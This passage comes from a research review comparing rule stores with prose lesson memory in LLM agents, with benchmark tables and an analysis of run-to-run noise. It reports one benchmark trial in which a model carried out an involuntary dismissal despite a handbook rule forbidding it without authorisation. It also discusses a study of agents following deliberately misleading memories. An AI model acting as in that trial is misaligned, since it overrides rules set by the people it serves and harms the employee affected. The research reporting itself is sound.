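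The quality of the reflection mattered too. When a model correctly detected, located and explained a single-step error, the agent avoided the error in 48.5% of tests, compared with 37.3% otherwise. When the model located the error correctly but explained it wrongly, the rate was only about 21%, calculated from the published group sizes. This suggests that step accuracy, the usual measure of failure attribution, is by itself a poor predictor of whether a lesson will help. It doesn't prove that a wrong explanation does harm, because such cases may come from harder tasks.

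Over a longer series of tasks, an agent may make the same kind of error many times. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) followed an agent through 500 financial calculation tasks while it learned from its failures. It failed 142 of them. A model had described each error and its cause, and the researchers compared the embeddings of these descriptions, counting two failures as related if the similarity exceeded 0.8. Of the 142 failures, 115 (81.0%) were related to at least one later failure, and 73 to at least five.

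The lessons evidently did not eliminate these errors, but the figure doesn't show how well they worked. All the tasks come from one field, so many error descriptions will sound alike, and each failure counts as recurring if it matches any later one. The figure also lacks a comparison with an agent that learned nothing, which might have made the same errors more often.

Rules for coding agents at Microsoft appear to have been much more successful. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes a shared file of prose rules that the agents load at the start of every session. When an accepted review comment identifies a mistake that could plausibly recur, an engineer adds a rule. One rule, for example, forbids disposing of a network client that another part of the program manages. The agent also checks its work against a list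 before submitting it, but no code enforces the rules.

The file grew from 5 to 18 main rules, 7 of which came from human reviewers and the rest from automated reviews, the agents' own discoveries and production errors. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of error over 11 sessions and found no recurrences in 74 "session-exposures". They counted an exposure for each session after an error's rule was added, whether or not the agent had a chance to make the error. Only four sessions were for generating code, and these account for at most 36 of the exposures. The study had no control group without the rules.

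The result is still encouraging because these rules avoid several weak points described in earlier sections. A reviewer identifies the error, an engineer decides how general the lesson should be, and nobody asks a model to rewrite the whole file. One rule required the agent to dispose of all such objects, but another forbade this for managed network clients, so the team narrowed the first. There were only 18 main rules, so the agent could read everything at the start of each session.

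### Failing the same task again

An agent that solves a task once after failing it may just be lucky. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, therefore had agents face each failed task three more times and counted the tasks they solved all three times.

Their system, Self-Direction, stores lessons in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, rather than as prose or rules. After a failure, the model reflects on the trajectory and writes up to 24 short examples of correct behaviour. The system uses these to train an adapter about 0.02% of the model's size, while the original weights stay frozen. It keeps a library of adapters and chooses one by comparing task descriptions. This saves space in the prompt, but a person can't read or correct an adapter.

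The tests covered 185 earlier failures by agents built on Qwen3.6-27B. For comparison, the same model retried without a lesson. Agents with and without a lesson had up to two attempts per encounter.

| Benchmark | Earlier failures | Solved on all three encounters, retrying only | Solved on all three, Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 101 | 6.9% | 19.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer terminal) | 44 | 13.6% | 15.9% |
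| Claw-Eval (office tools) | 40 | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Total | 185 | 9.7% | 18.9% |

The agent with adapters solved 35 tasks on all three encounters, compared with 18 for retrying. Of the 17 extra tasks, 13 came from GAIA, and on Terminal-Bench the difference was one task. Of the tasks solved on the first encounter, the agent with adapters solved 67.3% again on both later encounters, compared with 42.9% for retrying. It still failed more than four-fifths of the original tasks at least once in the three encounters.

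These figures don't show that storing lessons in weights works better than storing them as text, because the test of repeated encounters included no agent with written lessons. On a single pass through GAIA, Self-Direction solved 55.8% of tasks, 10.3 points more than an agent with reflections in its prompt. But Self-Direction also makes a final attempt without the adapter if the adapter doesn't help, which may account for some of that difference.

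In normal use, the system gives every task to the unchanged model first and loads an adapter only after that attempt fails. This protects tasks the model can already solve, since the wrong adapter made performance worse than no adapter. However, an agent could repeat a serious mistake before the stored lesson has any effect.

### Why a correct lesson may not help

If a lesson is correct and the agent still fails, the agent may not have used it. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found that agents often ignore condensed lessons. A large memory can make this worse. Nguyen and colleagues also studied an agent that could only add to its list of lessons while learning to label financial terms. Its accuracy peaked at 56.95% after 150 training steps. By step 1,000, the list had 919 entries and accuracy had fallen to 6.85%. No final answer could be found in 71.8% of the test outputs, so the agent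 was no longer following even the task's basic instructions.

A lesson can also be too specific. In the BenchTrace study, one reflection from a detective game gave the direction to walk from the police chief's office, which is of no use in another game. Following such advice can prevent the known error and still make the overall result worse. When the latest lesson came from a different Jericho game, AutoSkill avoided the target failure in 46.2% of tests, compared with 26.7% without memory. But its average game score was 17.6%, the lowest of all the designs, compared with 23.9% without memory.

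In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) examined what agents do with advice in their prompts. They wrote a helpful memory and a misleading but plausible one for each web task. They tested these on 77 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and on 231 tasks of their own with known traps.

How much a helpful memory improved success depended on the task. On the WebArena tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 40.3% of the time without memory and 41.6% with a helpful memory at every step. On the researchers' own tasks, the same memory format raised its success rate from 22.5% to 53.2%. The largest gains, 58 to 74 percentage points across four models, came on tasks where the memory supplied a required value that wasn't on the page. A correct lesson seems to help most when it contains information the agent can't find itself.

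Across five models on WebArena, the agent's first action matched the misleading advice in 63% to 72% of tasks, according to a language-model judge. On the tasks where Qwen3.5-27B followed the advice, its success rate was 23.5%, compared with 49.0% without memory. Showing the advice at every step harmed that model's performance more than showing it once. When the two Qwen models were given misleading advice and left the path they had taken without memory, they returned to it in only 7% to 15% of runs.

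The researchers argue that misleading advice hurts stronger agents more, because they follow it about as often as weaker agents do and lose more successes when they do. On the researchers' own tasks, Gemini 3 Flash lost 26.0 percentage points to misleading advice and Qwen3.5-9B lost 9.5. But Gemini also had more successes to lose. As a share of the tasks each could solve without memory, Gemini lost 79% and Qwen lost 88%, so the stronger agent did slightly better.

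The researchers selected the 77 WebArena tasks because memory had changed the outcome for at least one Qwen model, so the figures probably overstate how sensitive agents are to advice in general. The misleading memories were also written to deceive, whereas an agent's own lesson from a failure may be wrong in less harmful ways. But a valid lesson applied to the wrong task can mislead in the same way, by recommending a plausible action that the task doesn't call for.

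Warning Qwen3.5-27B to verify the memory before acting reduced the harm from misleading advice by 17.2 points, but also reduced the benefit of helpful advice by 11.0 points. The agent seems to have become less likely to follow advice in general, without getting much better at telling good advice from bad.

A more successful policy was to attempt each task without memory and use the helpful memory only after a failure. On WebArena, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate to 50.6%, compared with 41.6% when the agent always had the memory. On the researchers' own tasks, retrying without memory gained only 2 to 3 points, so the improvement there came mainly from the memory. The policy needs a reliable signal of failure and a task the agent can safely restart. It would not suit the shipping agent if the first attempt had already sent the cargo to the wrong port.

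## Direct tests of rule stores against verbal memory

In a direct test, verbal memory and a rule store get the same experience, and their results are compared. Shahmansoori ran the largest set of these tests, comparing PRECEPT with Reflexion and ExpeL in seven experiments.

### PRECEPT against two verbal agents

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and worked in three simulated domains. They had to find another port when one closed (logistics), replace a failed flight reservation (booking), and choose a working service when a connection to business software failed (integration). Most tasks came with a combination of five condition codes, and the agent had to find the option that worked for it.

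Shahmansoori strengthened both verbal agents by letting them filter their notes by condition code and search them by keyword as well as by meaning, and ExpeL also stored successful solutions directly. In the main comparison, the agents met each type of error three times in training. The test then mixed familiar combinations with harder, unfamiliar ones. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved on its first try, averaged over ten runs per domain.

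| Domain | Combinations | Options | PRECEPT | Reflexion | ExpeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 4 | 4 | 95.0% | 57.5% | 90.0% |
| Booking | 17 | 20 | 94.1% | 51.8% | 90.0% |
| Integration | 6 | 15 | 80.0% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Average | | | 89.7% | 48.6% | 74.4% |

PRECEPT's lead over Reflexion was significant in all three domains, but its lead over ExpeL was significant only in integration. The percentages are consistent with totals of 40 logistics tasks and 170 booking tasks, so PRECEPT solved about two more logistics tasks and seven more booking tasks than ExpeL.

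The difference may be larger than that near-tie suggests, because ExpeL's results varied between experiments. After three training exposures, ExpeL's first-try success rate in logistics was 90.0%, 85.0%, 72.5% and 68.5% in four experiments with slightly different setups. PRECEPT's rate stayed between 88.5% and 97.5%, and its lead over ExpeL ranged from 5 to 20 percentage points.

With retries, ExpeL almost caught up in logistics and booking, eventually solving 97.5% and 98.8% of tasks. Reflexion eventually solved only 80.0% of the logistics tasks. It had five attempts at each task and only four ports to choose from, so it probably kept returning to ports that had already failed. PRECEPT's code prevents this, which is an advantage unrelated to how it looks up rules.

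### Answers chosen by a hash function

Shahmansoori designed the tasks so that an agent can't work out the answer by reasoning. The test program joins the condition codes into a key and passes the key through MD5, a hash function that turns any text into a random-looking number. That number determines the correct port. The same key always leads to the same port, but changing one code effectively picks a new port at random.

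Suppose an agent has learned the answers to three orders, with three codes each instead of five (an invented example):

| Order | Correct port |
|---|---|
| EXPRESS+HAZMAT+PORT-503 | Hamburg |
| COLD+HAZMAT+PORT-503 | Hamburg |
| BULK+HAZMAT+PORT-503 | Antwerp |

An agent that reads all three notes could reasonably conclude that hazardous goods go through Hamburg when the usual port is closed. Two of the three cases support this rule, but following it would send the bulk order to the wrong port. Exact lookup avoids the mistake because it returns only the entry for the bulk order.

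Suppose a new order arrives with the codes FRAGILE+HAZMAT+PORT-503. It shares two of four distinct codes with each stored order, so its similarity to each is 1/2. Two of its three neighbours have Hamburg as their port. But the hash function assigns the new order's port independently of theirs, so with four ports Hamburg is right only a quarter of the time, no more often than a random guess. A hash table would do no better, because it has no entry for the new key.

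In real shipping, an agent could draw conclusions about an order from similar ones. A port that accepts express and refrigerated hazardous goods will probably accept fragile ones too. These tests instead measure how well an agent recalls arbitrary pairs. They don't measure whether a lesson carries over to similar cases, which is a main reason for writing lessons in prose. Shahmansoori calls the design a stress test for exact retrieval and acknowledges that approximate methods may do better where conditions and solutions are related in meaning.

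This problem doesn't seem to have affected ExpeL very often, though. ExpeL solved 90% of the Booking tasks on the first try, even though Booking had by far the most combinations. Filtering notes by condition code may have been enough to find the right one.

### Conditions that narrow the gap

In a pilot run with only one condition per task, where there are no overlapping keys to confuse, the verbal agents matched PRECEPT once they had encountered each error at least three times. This was only one run, but it doesn't fit the earlier theoretical estimate, which gave PRECEPT a 1.7-fold advantage even with one condition.

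Shahmansoori then returned to five conditions and varied the amount of training, testing the agents only on combinations they had already seen. The table shows first-try success for three of the five training amounts.

| Domain | Training exposures | PRECEPT | Reflexion | ExpeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 1 | 77.5% | 67.5% | 77.5% |
| Logistics | 3 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| Logistics | 5 | 87.5% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
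| Integration | 1 | 63.3% | 35.0% | 41.7% |
| Integration | 3 | 100.0% | 38.3% | 48.3% |
| Integration | 5 | 98.3% | 46.7% | 48.3% |

After one exposure, none of the differences was significant. PRECEPT and ExpeL tied in logistics, and the results in integration varied too much between runs to confirm PRECEPT's lead. The differences grew with more training, mostly because PRECEPT improved. Shahmansoori argues that extra training can confuse a verbal agent, since Reflexion's success rate in logistics fell from 75.0% after two exposures to 55.0% after four. But the rate rose again to 72.5% after five, and each figure seems to come from about 40 tasks, so these changes could easily be due to chance.

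PRECEPT also improved fastest when the agents kept learning during the test. After one training exposure, its first-try success rate in logistics rose from 44.8% the first time it encountered a combination to 100% the fourth time. ExpeL's rate rose from 36.6% to 85.0%, and Reflexion's rose from 38.8% to 67.5%.

Another experiment trained the agents on single conditions and tested them on combinations of two or three:

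| Test | PRECEPT | Reflexion | ExpeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics, two conditions | 100.0% | 57.3% | 47.7% |
| Logistics, three conditions | 78.0% | 43.0% | 40.0% |
| Integration, two conditions | 41.7% | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Integration, three conditions | 49.0% | 17.0% | 25.0% |

PRECEPT solved every two-condition logistics task after training on single conditions, so its answers can't have come from hashing the full key. They presumably followed the order of priority that Shahmansoori had built into PRECEPT. Shahmansoori doesn't mention giving this order to the verbal agents, so the result may owe more to knowing the priorities than to keeping rules in a table. Retries also removed most of the gap in logistics, where the verbal agents eventually solved 93% to 98% of tasks.

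PRECEPT does much worse when its keys don't match. On integration tasks unlike those in its training, it solved 24.4% on the first try, or 35.1% when a model could also rewrite its general instructions. Shahmansoori did not run the verbal agents on these tasks, so it is unclear whether PRECEPT would still have outperformed them.

### When the correct answers change

The test program can change nearly all the answers at once by adding a different piece of text to each key before hashing it. After training the agents, Shahmansoori made this change, which altered more than 93% of the answers, and then let the agents meet each combination four more times. In a matching experiment, the answers stayed the same. The table compares first-try success in logistics.

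| Encounter | PRECEPT | Reflexion | ExpeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, answers unchanged | 88.5% | 58.0% | 68.5% |
| First, answers changed | 28.3% | 40.0% | 35.7% |
| Second, answers changed | 72.7% | 43.7% | 53.3% |
| Third, answers changed | 75.8% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| Fourth, answers changed | 83.3% | 43.8% | 77.1% |

PRECEPT had the lowest success at the first encounter because its code applies a stored rule whenever the key matches, and most of its rules were now wrong. The verbal agents had applied their lessons less reliably, so their success fell less when those lessons became outdated.

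The paper's headline figure for this experiment is PRECEPT's 55-point recovery, from 28.3% to 83.3%. The gain is so large partly because PRECEPT started so low. Its first-encounter success was 60 points lower with the change than without it, so the recovery does not fully make up the loss. ExpeL started higher, gained 41 points and finished 6 points behind PRECEPT. Both final figures come from eight runs, because technical failures spoiled two others, and their 95% intervals extend about 30 points either side. PRECEPT's final lead over Reflexion was significant.

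Averaged over the four encounters, first-try success was 65% for PRECEPT, 58% for ExpeL and 48% for Reflexion. PRECEPT had made up for its poor start by the second encounter. That start would matter more if answers changed almost as often as the same combination came up, or if a single wrong booking were very expensive.

Shahmansoori suggests that Reflexion failed to recover because its old and new reflections contradicted each other and it couldn't delete the old ones. That may be right, but ExpeL also keeps lessons in prose and recovered well, so prose alone doesn't prevent recovery.

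In the integration domain, PRECEPT led from the first encounter, with 37.5% against 11.5% for Reflexion and 7.0% for ExpeL. By the fourth encounter, PRECEPT scored 60.7%, Reflexion 19.8% and ExpeL 29.7%. PRECEPT and ExpeL improved by almost the same amount, 23.2 and 22.7 points. The verbal agents had done poorly in this domain even when the answers stayed the same.

The effects were smaller when Shahmansoori gave the agents documents that recommended real but wrong options. PRECEPT's first-try success fell by 5 points in both logistics and integration, while the changes for the verbal agents ranged from −3.3 to +2.5 points. Five points is about two logistics tasks or three integration tasks, so the differences between the agents may be due to chance.

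### Why the verbal agents failed in integration

Integration has two correct answers, `salesforce-backup` and `hubspot-v2`. The options also include the plain brand names `salesforce` and `hubspot`, which are always wrong. In the logs, Reflexion chose `salesforce` on all five attempts at tasks that required `salesforce-backup`. ExpeL sometimes identified the correct name in its written reasoning but then answered with the brand name.

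In one experiment without false documents, ExpeL solved exactly half of the integration tasks in each of ten runs, and retries didn't help. This would happen if two names were each correct for half of the combinations and ExpeL could produce only one of them. Judging by the logs, the name it couldn't produce was probably `salesforce-backup`. Much of PRECEPT's lead in this domain may come from ExpeL's failure to produce that one name. ExpeL did nearly as well as PRECEPT in booking, where the options are codes such as DL-123 and there was no familiar brand name for it to default to.

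The models also did not always use helpful advice. In one run that Shahmansoori examined, the model failed three of six integration tasks because it either never applied the correct insights in its prompt or stopped using them after a few attempts.

These failures are better evidence for bypassing the model than against storing lessons as prose. The correct name was in ExpeL's memory and in its prompt, but the model got it wrong when writing its answer. ExpeL would have avoided the error if code had copied the name from the prose note into the action, and PRECEPT might make the same error if it had to pass its retrieved answer through the model.

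Stronger models probably copy names more reliably than GPT-4o-mini, but they can still break a rule they have read. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark on following long workplace handbooks, includes a rule that only two named people may authorise an involuntary dismissal. In one trial, a vice-president who was not one of the two ordered a dismissal by email. The model looked for written authorisation from the two people, found none, and went ahead with the dismissal. It was running at its highest reasoning setting, and the benchmark's models date from mid-2026.

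How the prompt presents a rule also matters. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) examines a memory system that retrieved the passage with the relevant rule in all 20 test scenarios. The model still failed to apply the rule in 13 of them, and in 12 of those 13 its prompt contained the rule's original wording. The rule was one remark among many in one of ten retrieved passages. Changing how the rule was stored would have helped only if it also changed how the rule appeared in the prompt.

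No one appears to have independently replicated the PRECEPT experiments, either with a 2026 model or on tasks whose answers make sense. Researchers have compared text with code in other systems, and some of those tests isolate the difference better.

### The same rule as text and as code

In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same evidence from past failures, either as a lesson written in the prompt or as a lesson enforced by code. The model, the test tasks and the number of allowed actions were the same in both conditions.

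One lesson from ScienceWorld, the simulated science lab, is that an agent measuring an object's temperature has to "focus on" the thermometer before it focuses on the object. The wrong order can end the attempt immediately. To turn this lesson into code, a language model picks one of six rule types, such as "do A once before B", and fills in the details. A fixed program converts the result into a guard that blocks the wrong action.

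The system then tests each guard by replaying old attempts. It accepts a guard that would have blocked an action in at least 30% of the failed attempts while blocking few useful actions. This test is less strict than the one used by Wen and colleagues, who rejected any rule that blocked even one successful action.

With DeepSeek-V4-flash, the agent broke the rule in 70% of ScienceWorld attempts, whether or not the lesson was in its prompt. In WebShop, where the guards mostly stop pointless repetition, the rate was 40% without the lesson and 39% with it. Guards reduced these rates to 0% and 1%, but that is nearly automatic, because Zhao and colleagues counted violations with the same guards that blocked them. The task scores are better evidence, and the table gives the average ScienceWorld score, out of 100, on 60 tasks per model.

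| Model | No added rule | Rule as text | Rule as guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 44.5 | 44.3 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.7 | 40.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8 | 30.9 | 36.7 |

All three models scored higher with the rule as a guard than with the rule as text, though the difference for Qwen3-8B could be chance. They also scored lower with the rule as text than with no added rule, but the drop for DeepSeek-V4-flash was negligible. In WebShop, guards raised the score by 8 points, while a fixed set of text lessons raised it by 3.3 points, a gain that could be chance.

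In a further test with GPT-4.1-mini, when the agent broke a rule, the scaffold showed it the rule but did not block the action. This raised the score by 5.7 points, compared with 8.6 when the scaffold also blocked the action. Showing the rule at the right moment may therefore account for much of the gain, although the same text did not help when it was in the prompt throughout.

*FIRE* (2026) supports the idea that timing matters. Code watched for certain events and then showed the agent advice drawn from earlier failures. On tasks where the advice applied, the agent succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts with it and 11 of 28 without it. When the agent saw irrelevant messages at the same moments, it succeeded 10 times, so interruption alone didn't help. The sample is small, and the difference between the real and irrelevant messages falls just short of significance (p = 0.061). The advice itself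 was still prose, and code controlled only when it appeared.

Some of the MetaAct results are less clear than the main comparison. Over three runs on ScienceWorld, the full system averaged a score of 50.8 and still broke rules in 16.7% of attempts, perhaps because that count covers more rules. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, MetaAct tied with Reflexion at 95.5%, but it learned no guards there because the agent rarely failed. Reflexion also had up to three attempts at each task.

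Guards can also greatly reduce an agent's success rate. Zhao and colleagues ran AgentSpec for comparison, which enforces rules that a language model writes before the agent starts. With AgentSpec, the agent solved 33.6% of the ALFWorld tasks and none of the 100 WebShop tasks. A basic agent without rules solved 85.1% on ALFWorld and 12% on WebShop.

In the earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, rules in code also beat rules in the prompt. Every system used GPT-4o and was tested on all 134 ALFWorld test tasks. An agent with only the code rules solved 90.3% of them, seven tasks more than ExpeL (85.1%). Reflexion solved 82.7%, and an agent without memory solved 76.9%. Each system learned in its own way, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the form in which lessons are stored.

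### Structured lessons that the model reads

In other tests, each lesson has a fixed structure, but the model still has to read and apply it. *LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 read discharge notes from real hospital records and propose billing codes. The researchers collected 1,028 mismatches between its codes and the official ones from 25 practice notes and stored them in three ways. Each structured entry contained the type of error, the codes involved, an explanation and a lesson. The score is F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the correct codes and proposes few wrong ones.

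| Memory | F1, procedure codes | F1, diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 41.1% |
| Raw examples of errors | 12.1% | 42.5% |
| Reflection in prose | 11.7% | 42.1% |
| Structured entries | 17.4% | 42.6% |

The structured entries clearly improved procedure coding compared with no memory. They also scored well above the prose reflection, but Ghaffari and colleagues did not test that difference for significance. For diagnosis codes, the format made almost no difference. The system sends lessons about missed codes to the model that proposes codes, and lessons about wrong codes to a second model that reviews the proposed codes. Some of the gain may come from this sorting. On a separate set of 250 notes, structured memory did not significantly change F1 for either type of code.

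*EnvPilot* (2026) tests an agent that sets up software. The agent succeeded in 75.0% of cases when its experience was stored as a problem, a solution and an action, and in 67.0% when it was stored as unstructured descriptions. It also scored 67.0% with the structured form and a simpler search, so the format helped only in combination with a good search. In *Learning How to Remember* (2026), an agent with natural-language lessons scored 5 to 13 points lower on ALFWorld than the full system with structured memory.

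How an agent looks up a lesson can matter even when the lesson is written in prose. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), an agent played noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent and stored written reflections on past positions. When it searched by the exact state of the board, it found the matching case practically every time. When it searched by a description of the board in words, it sometimes missed the case, and it drew fewer games. The agent benefited from exact matching, as PRECEPT does, even though its lessons were not structured.

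Searching by meaning can also miss rules that apply everywhere. *Decision Context* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to include "USD" with amounts, which doesn't resemble the questions it applies to. The same study found that agents followed direct instructions more consistently than descriptions of past corrections. Adding a one-sentence reason to each rule didn't help and sometimes made the results slightly worse. Reflexion-style lessons usually include such a reason, so some of their weakness may come from how the model writes them rather than from the use of prose.

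At least one comparison favours text over code. *Metis* (2026) describes an agent that keeps written lessons and also turns repeated procedures into small programs it can run. Compared with no memory, text alone raised its accuracy by 6.2 points, code alone by 4.1, and both together by 10.6. The programs carry out useful procedures rather than block bad actions, so the result doesn't contradict the MetaAct comparison.

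## Why the two designs are hard to compare fairly

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) notes that in studies of agents that learn from experience, the same method can look effective on one benchmark and useless on another, and that rankings of methods change from paper to paper. Comparisons between rule stores and verbal memory are especially prone to such inconsistency because the two designs differ in many ways at once.

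### Several changes at once

PRECEPT differs from Reflexion in format, lookup and enforcement, and it can also rewrite the agent's general instructions. Shahmansoori describes these parts as interdependent, so that removing any one weakens the others. If so, PRECEPT's 41-point lead over Reflexion on the first try comes from all the parts working together. The lead doesn't show how well prose lessons would have done with PRECEPT's exact lookup or its ban on failed options.

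Even experiments designed to isolate the format can change something else. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned the same trajectories into either a cleaned-up record of steps ("workflow memory") or a skill, a document with a standard layout. On one set of computer-terminal tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent did 23 to 44 points better with skills. On another, Google's Gemini agent did better with workflow memory in five of six comparisons. But the agent received workflow memory directly, while skills were files it could open during the task, so the experiment compares two combinations of format and delivery.

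The quality of the lessons can matter more than which design stores them. *SoK*, a review of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), cites a benchmark on which curated skills raised success by 16.2 points on average, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3. This 17.5-point gap is larger than many of the differences between formats in the previous section. If one system stores checked rules and the other stores a model's guesses, a comparison between them may mostly measure the effect of checking.

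*RPMS* (2026) separates two such factors, rules and memories of past attempts. Its agent attempted the 134 ALFWorld tasks with rules, with memories, with both and with neither, while the model and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, rules and memories together added 23.9 points, and rules alone added 14.9. The rules and memories both reached the model as text in its prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of enforcing rules.

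*AgenticSTS* (2026) tests agents on long tasks under five conditions, which it describes as an incomplete set of combinations. Two neighbouring conditions differ in both the prompt and a filter on the agent's knowledge, so nobody can tell which of these caused the difference in results.

### Noise between identical runs

Jayaram and colleagues found that runs of their memory system varied even with the sampling temperature set to zero and the random seed fixed, which they had expected to make runs comparable. Across identical runs of DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 168 AppWorld test tasks, about 32 tasks switched between success and failure, although the total number of successes barely changed.

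That figure gives an estimate of how large a difference chance alone can produce. Suppose that each of the 32 changed tasks is equally likely to be a gain (+1) or a loss (−1), independently of the others. Each then has a variance of 1, and the variances add up:

standard deviation of the net difference = √32 ≈ 5.7 tasks

5.7 / 168 ≈ 3.4 percentage points

The five-task threshold that Jayaram and colleagues use for noise is therefore less than one standard deviation. Under these assumptions, two runs of the same system would differ by more than five tasks about 38% of the time. Chance would produce a difference of about 11 tasks (6.6 points) or more in only one comparison in twenty.

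Their own results for DeepSeek-V3.2 look different against this yardstick:

| Comparison | Difference | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All 191 guidelines against no memory | 16 tasks | 2.8 |
| All 191 against the short list of 12 | 11 tasks | 1.9 |
| All 191 against the 47 with most support | 6 tasks | 1.1 |

The benefit of memory is probably real. The full set's advantage over the short list is borderline, although it was described as "well above noise". If ALFWorld runs were equally noisy, the seven-task lead of Wen and colleagues' code rules over ExpeL would be about 1.4 standard deviations.

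The independence assumption may understate the noise, because AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios and related tasks may tend to change together. But Jayaram and colleagues saw tasks from the same scenario change in opposite directions after unrelated edits to the prompt. Noise will also differ between models and benchmarks. GPT-5.4's accuracy without memory had a standard deviation of 3.6 points between runs on the ARC-AGI puzzles that Zhang and colleagues used to test consolidation, while the IBM figures imply about 2.4 points for a single run.

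Repeating the runs reduces the noise slowly, by a factor of the square root of the number of runs. A five-task difference would reach two standard deviations only after about five runs of each system.

An agent that builds its memory while it works has a further source of noise, because a lucky or unlucky early result changes the lessons it stores, and those affect every later task. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two such systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, three times each on web tasks. Results varied more between runs with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one comparison.

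ReasoningBank improved success on WebArena by an average of 1.5 points over three runs. A difference that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and researchers who did only one run might have reported either a success or a failure.

### A lead that came from the scaffold

Jayaram and colleagues also compared their system with the playbook method ACE. They ran both with DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same test tasks, and their system completed 89.3% against 80.4% for ACE. But the ACE agent came with a different prompt template and a longer set of worked examples, and it was already weaker before it had any memory:

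| System | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's guidelines | 79.8% | 89.3% | 9.5 points |
| ACE | 72.0% | 80.4% | 8.4 points |
| Difference | 7.8 points | 8.9 points | 1.1 points |

Most of the 8.9-point lead therefore came from the scaffold. The remaining 1.1 points corresponds to fewer than two tasks. Since it is a difference between two gains, its standard deviation is √2 × 3.4, or about 4.8 points, so it is not evidence that either memory is better.

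Subtracting the baselines only partly corrects the comparison, because an agent that fails more tasks has more room to improve. IBM's system eliminated a net 47% of the failures its agent had without memory, and ACE eliminated 30%. Whether the two memories are equally good depends on which measure is right, and only testing both memories in the same scaffold could settle that.

With the weaker model gpt-oss-120b, IBM's system first appeared to beat ACE by 1.2 points. A second run of the same configuration scored the same as ACE, and the researchers now call the result a tie. They give no baseline for the ACE agent with this model, so the scaffold's effect could be masking a difference in either direction.

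Such effects are common. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models with ten combinations of scaffold and memory. Using only the scaffolds' built-in memory, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 59.8% of cases in the Hermes scaffold and 46.0% in Claude Code. Adding a separate memory system lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases, and no memory system was best for every model. The problem is hard to avoid with rule stores. A scaffold has to recognise conditions and intercept actions before it can apply a rule, so a rule store is likely to come with its own scaffold.

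Faults in the scaffold can also make an effective memory look useless. IBM first tested the memory in CUGA, its multi-agent assistant, on 50 tasks and found no significant effect. The researchers later discovered that a bug had prevented the agent from saving anything to the store. A researcher who wanted to show that memory doesn't help might never have looked for the bug. In another case, a model rejected one of the settings and the software ignored the error. Every task failed after a single model call, but the log looked plausible.

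### How the choice of tasks favours one design

Exact lookup can help only when a situation recurs under the same key. Suppose a rule store leads verbal memory by 20 points on orders with familiar keys but trails by 10 points on new ones. If r is the share of familiar orders, then

overall lead = 20r − 10(1 − r)

The two designs tie when a third of the orders are familiar. A researcher who tests mostly familiar orders will find that the rule store wins, and one who tests mostly new orders will find that verbal memory does. Each result would be correct for the tasks tested.

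Some benchmarks are designed to reward exact recall, as with Shahmansoori's hash-assigned answers and much of *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents. In *DreamBench-SWE*, the final task depends on an arbitrary token from an earlier session, which the agent must have stored because it cannot infer it. These benchmarks cleanly test whether a memory preserves details, but they do not measure whether a lesson carries over to a different case. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) instead gives its tasks a hidden structure that an agent can discover through experience. Without such a structure, a stronger model with no memory could score higher because it is better at the tasks.

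*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls the opportunities for reuse directly. It builds streams of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning in which a later task can reuse part of an earlier solution, its evidence or its workflow, and compares them with "naive" streams, where earlier work is not guaranteed to be useful.

According to the abstract of *AGENTCL*, streams with controlled reuse were better at showing which memory designs learn well, while naive streams and separate held-out tasks often showed little gain and could expose harm. The naive-stream results make sense, because a memory full of irrelevant lessons is more likely to distract an agent than help it. A fair comparison therefore needs both kinds of stream. *Always-On Agents* cites this benchmark for nearly the opposite finding, that naive streams hide the harm memory can do and that the harm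 appears only when reuse is controlled.

The order of the tasks also matters, and WebArena's default order starts with easier ones. In Ye and colleagues' runs, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the early tasks and fewer than 40% of those after the first 150. The agent with ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher than the agent without memory in this order, but 4.5 points lower when they shuffled the tasks. An agent that starts with easy tasks collects mostly good lessons before it needs them. Users bring requests in any order, so an agent serving them would not get this benefit.

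*LifeMem* (2026) reports a similar effect for another memory system. GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1 when tasks were grouped by scenario and 39.6 when they came in random order. Holding back new trajectories until five of the same type had accumulated recovered about 45% of the loss. *AgentStream* (2026) runs the same tasks in three random orders and reports each result separately, so readers can see whether a method's advantage depends on the order.

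### Supplied keys

Shahmansoori's test generator supplied the condition codes, and a program with fixed rules read each task. If software had to extract the codes from emails instead, its mistakes could cancel the benefit of exact lookup.

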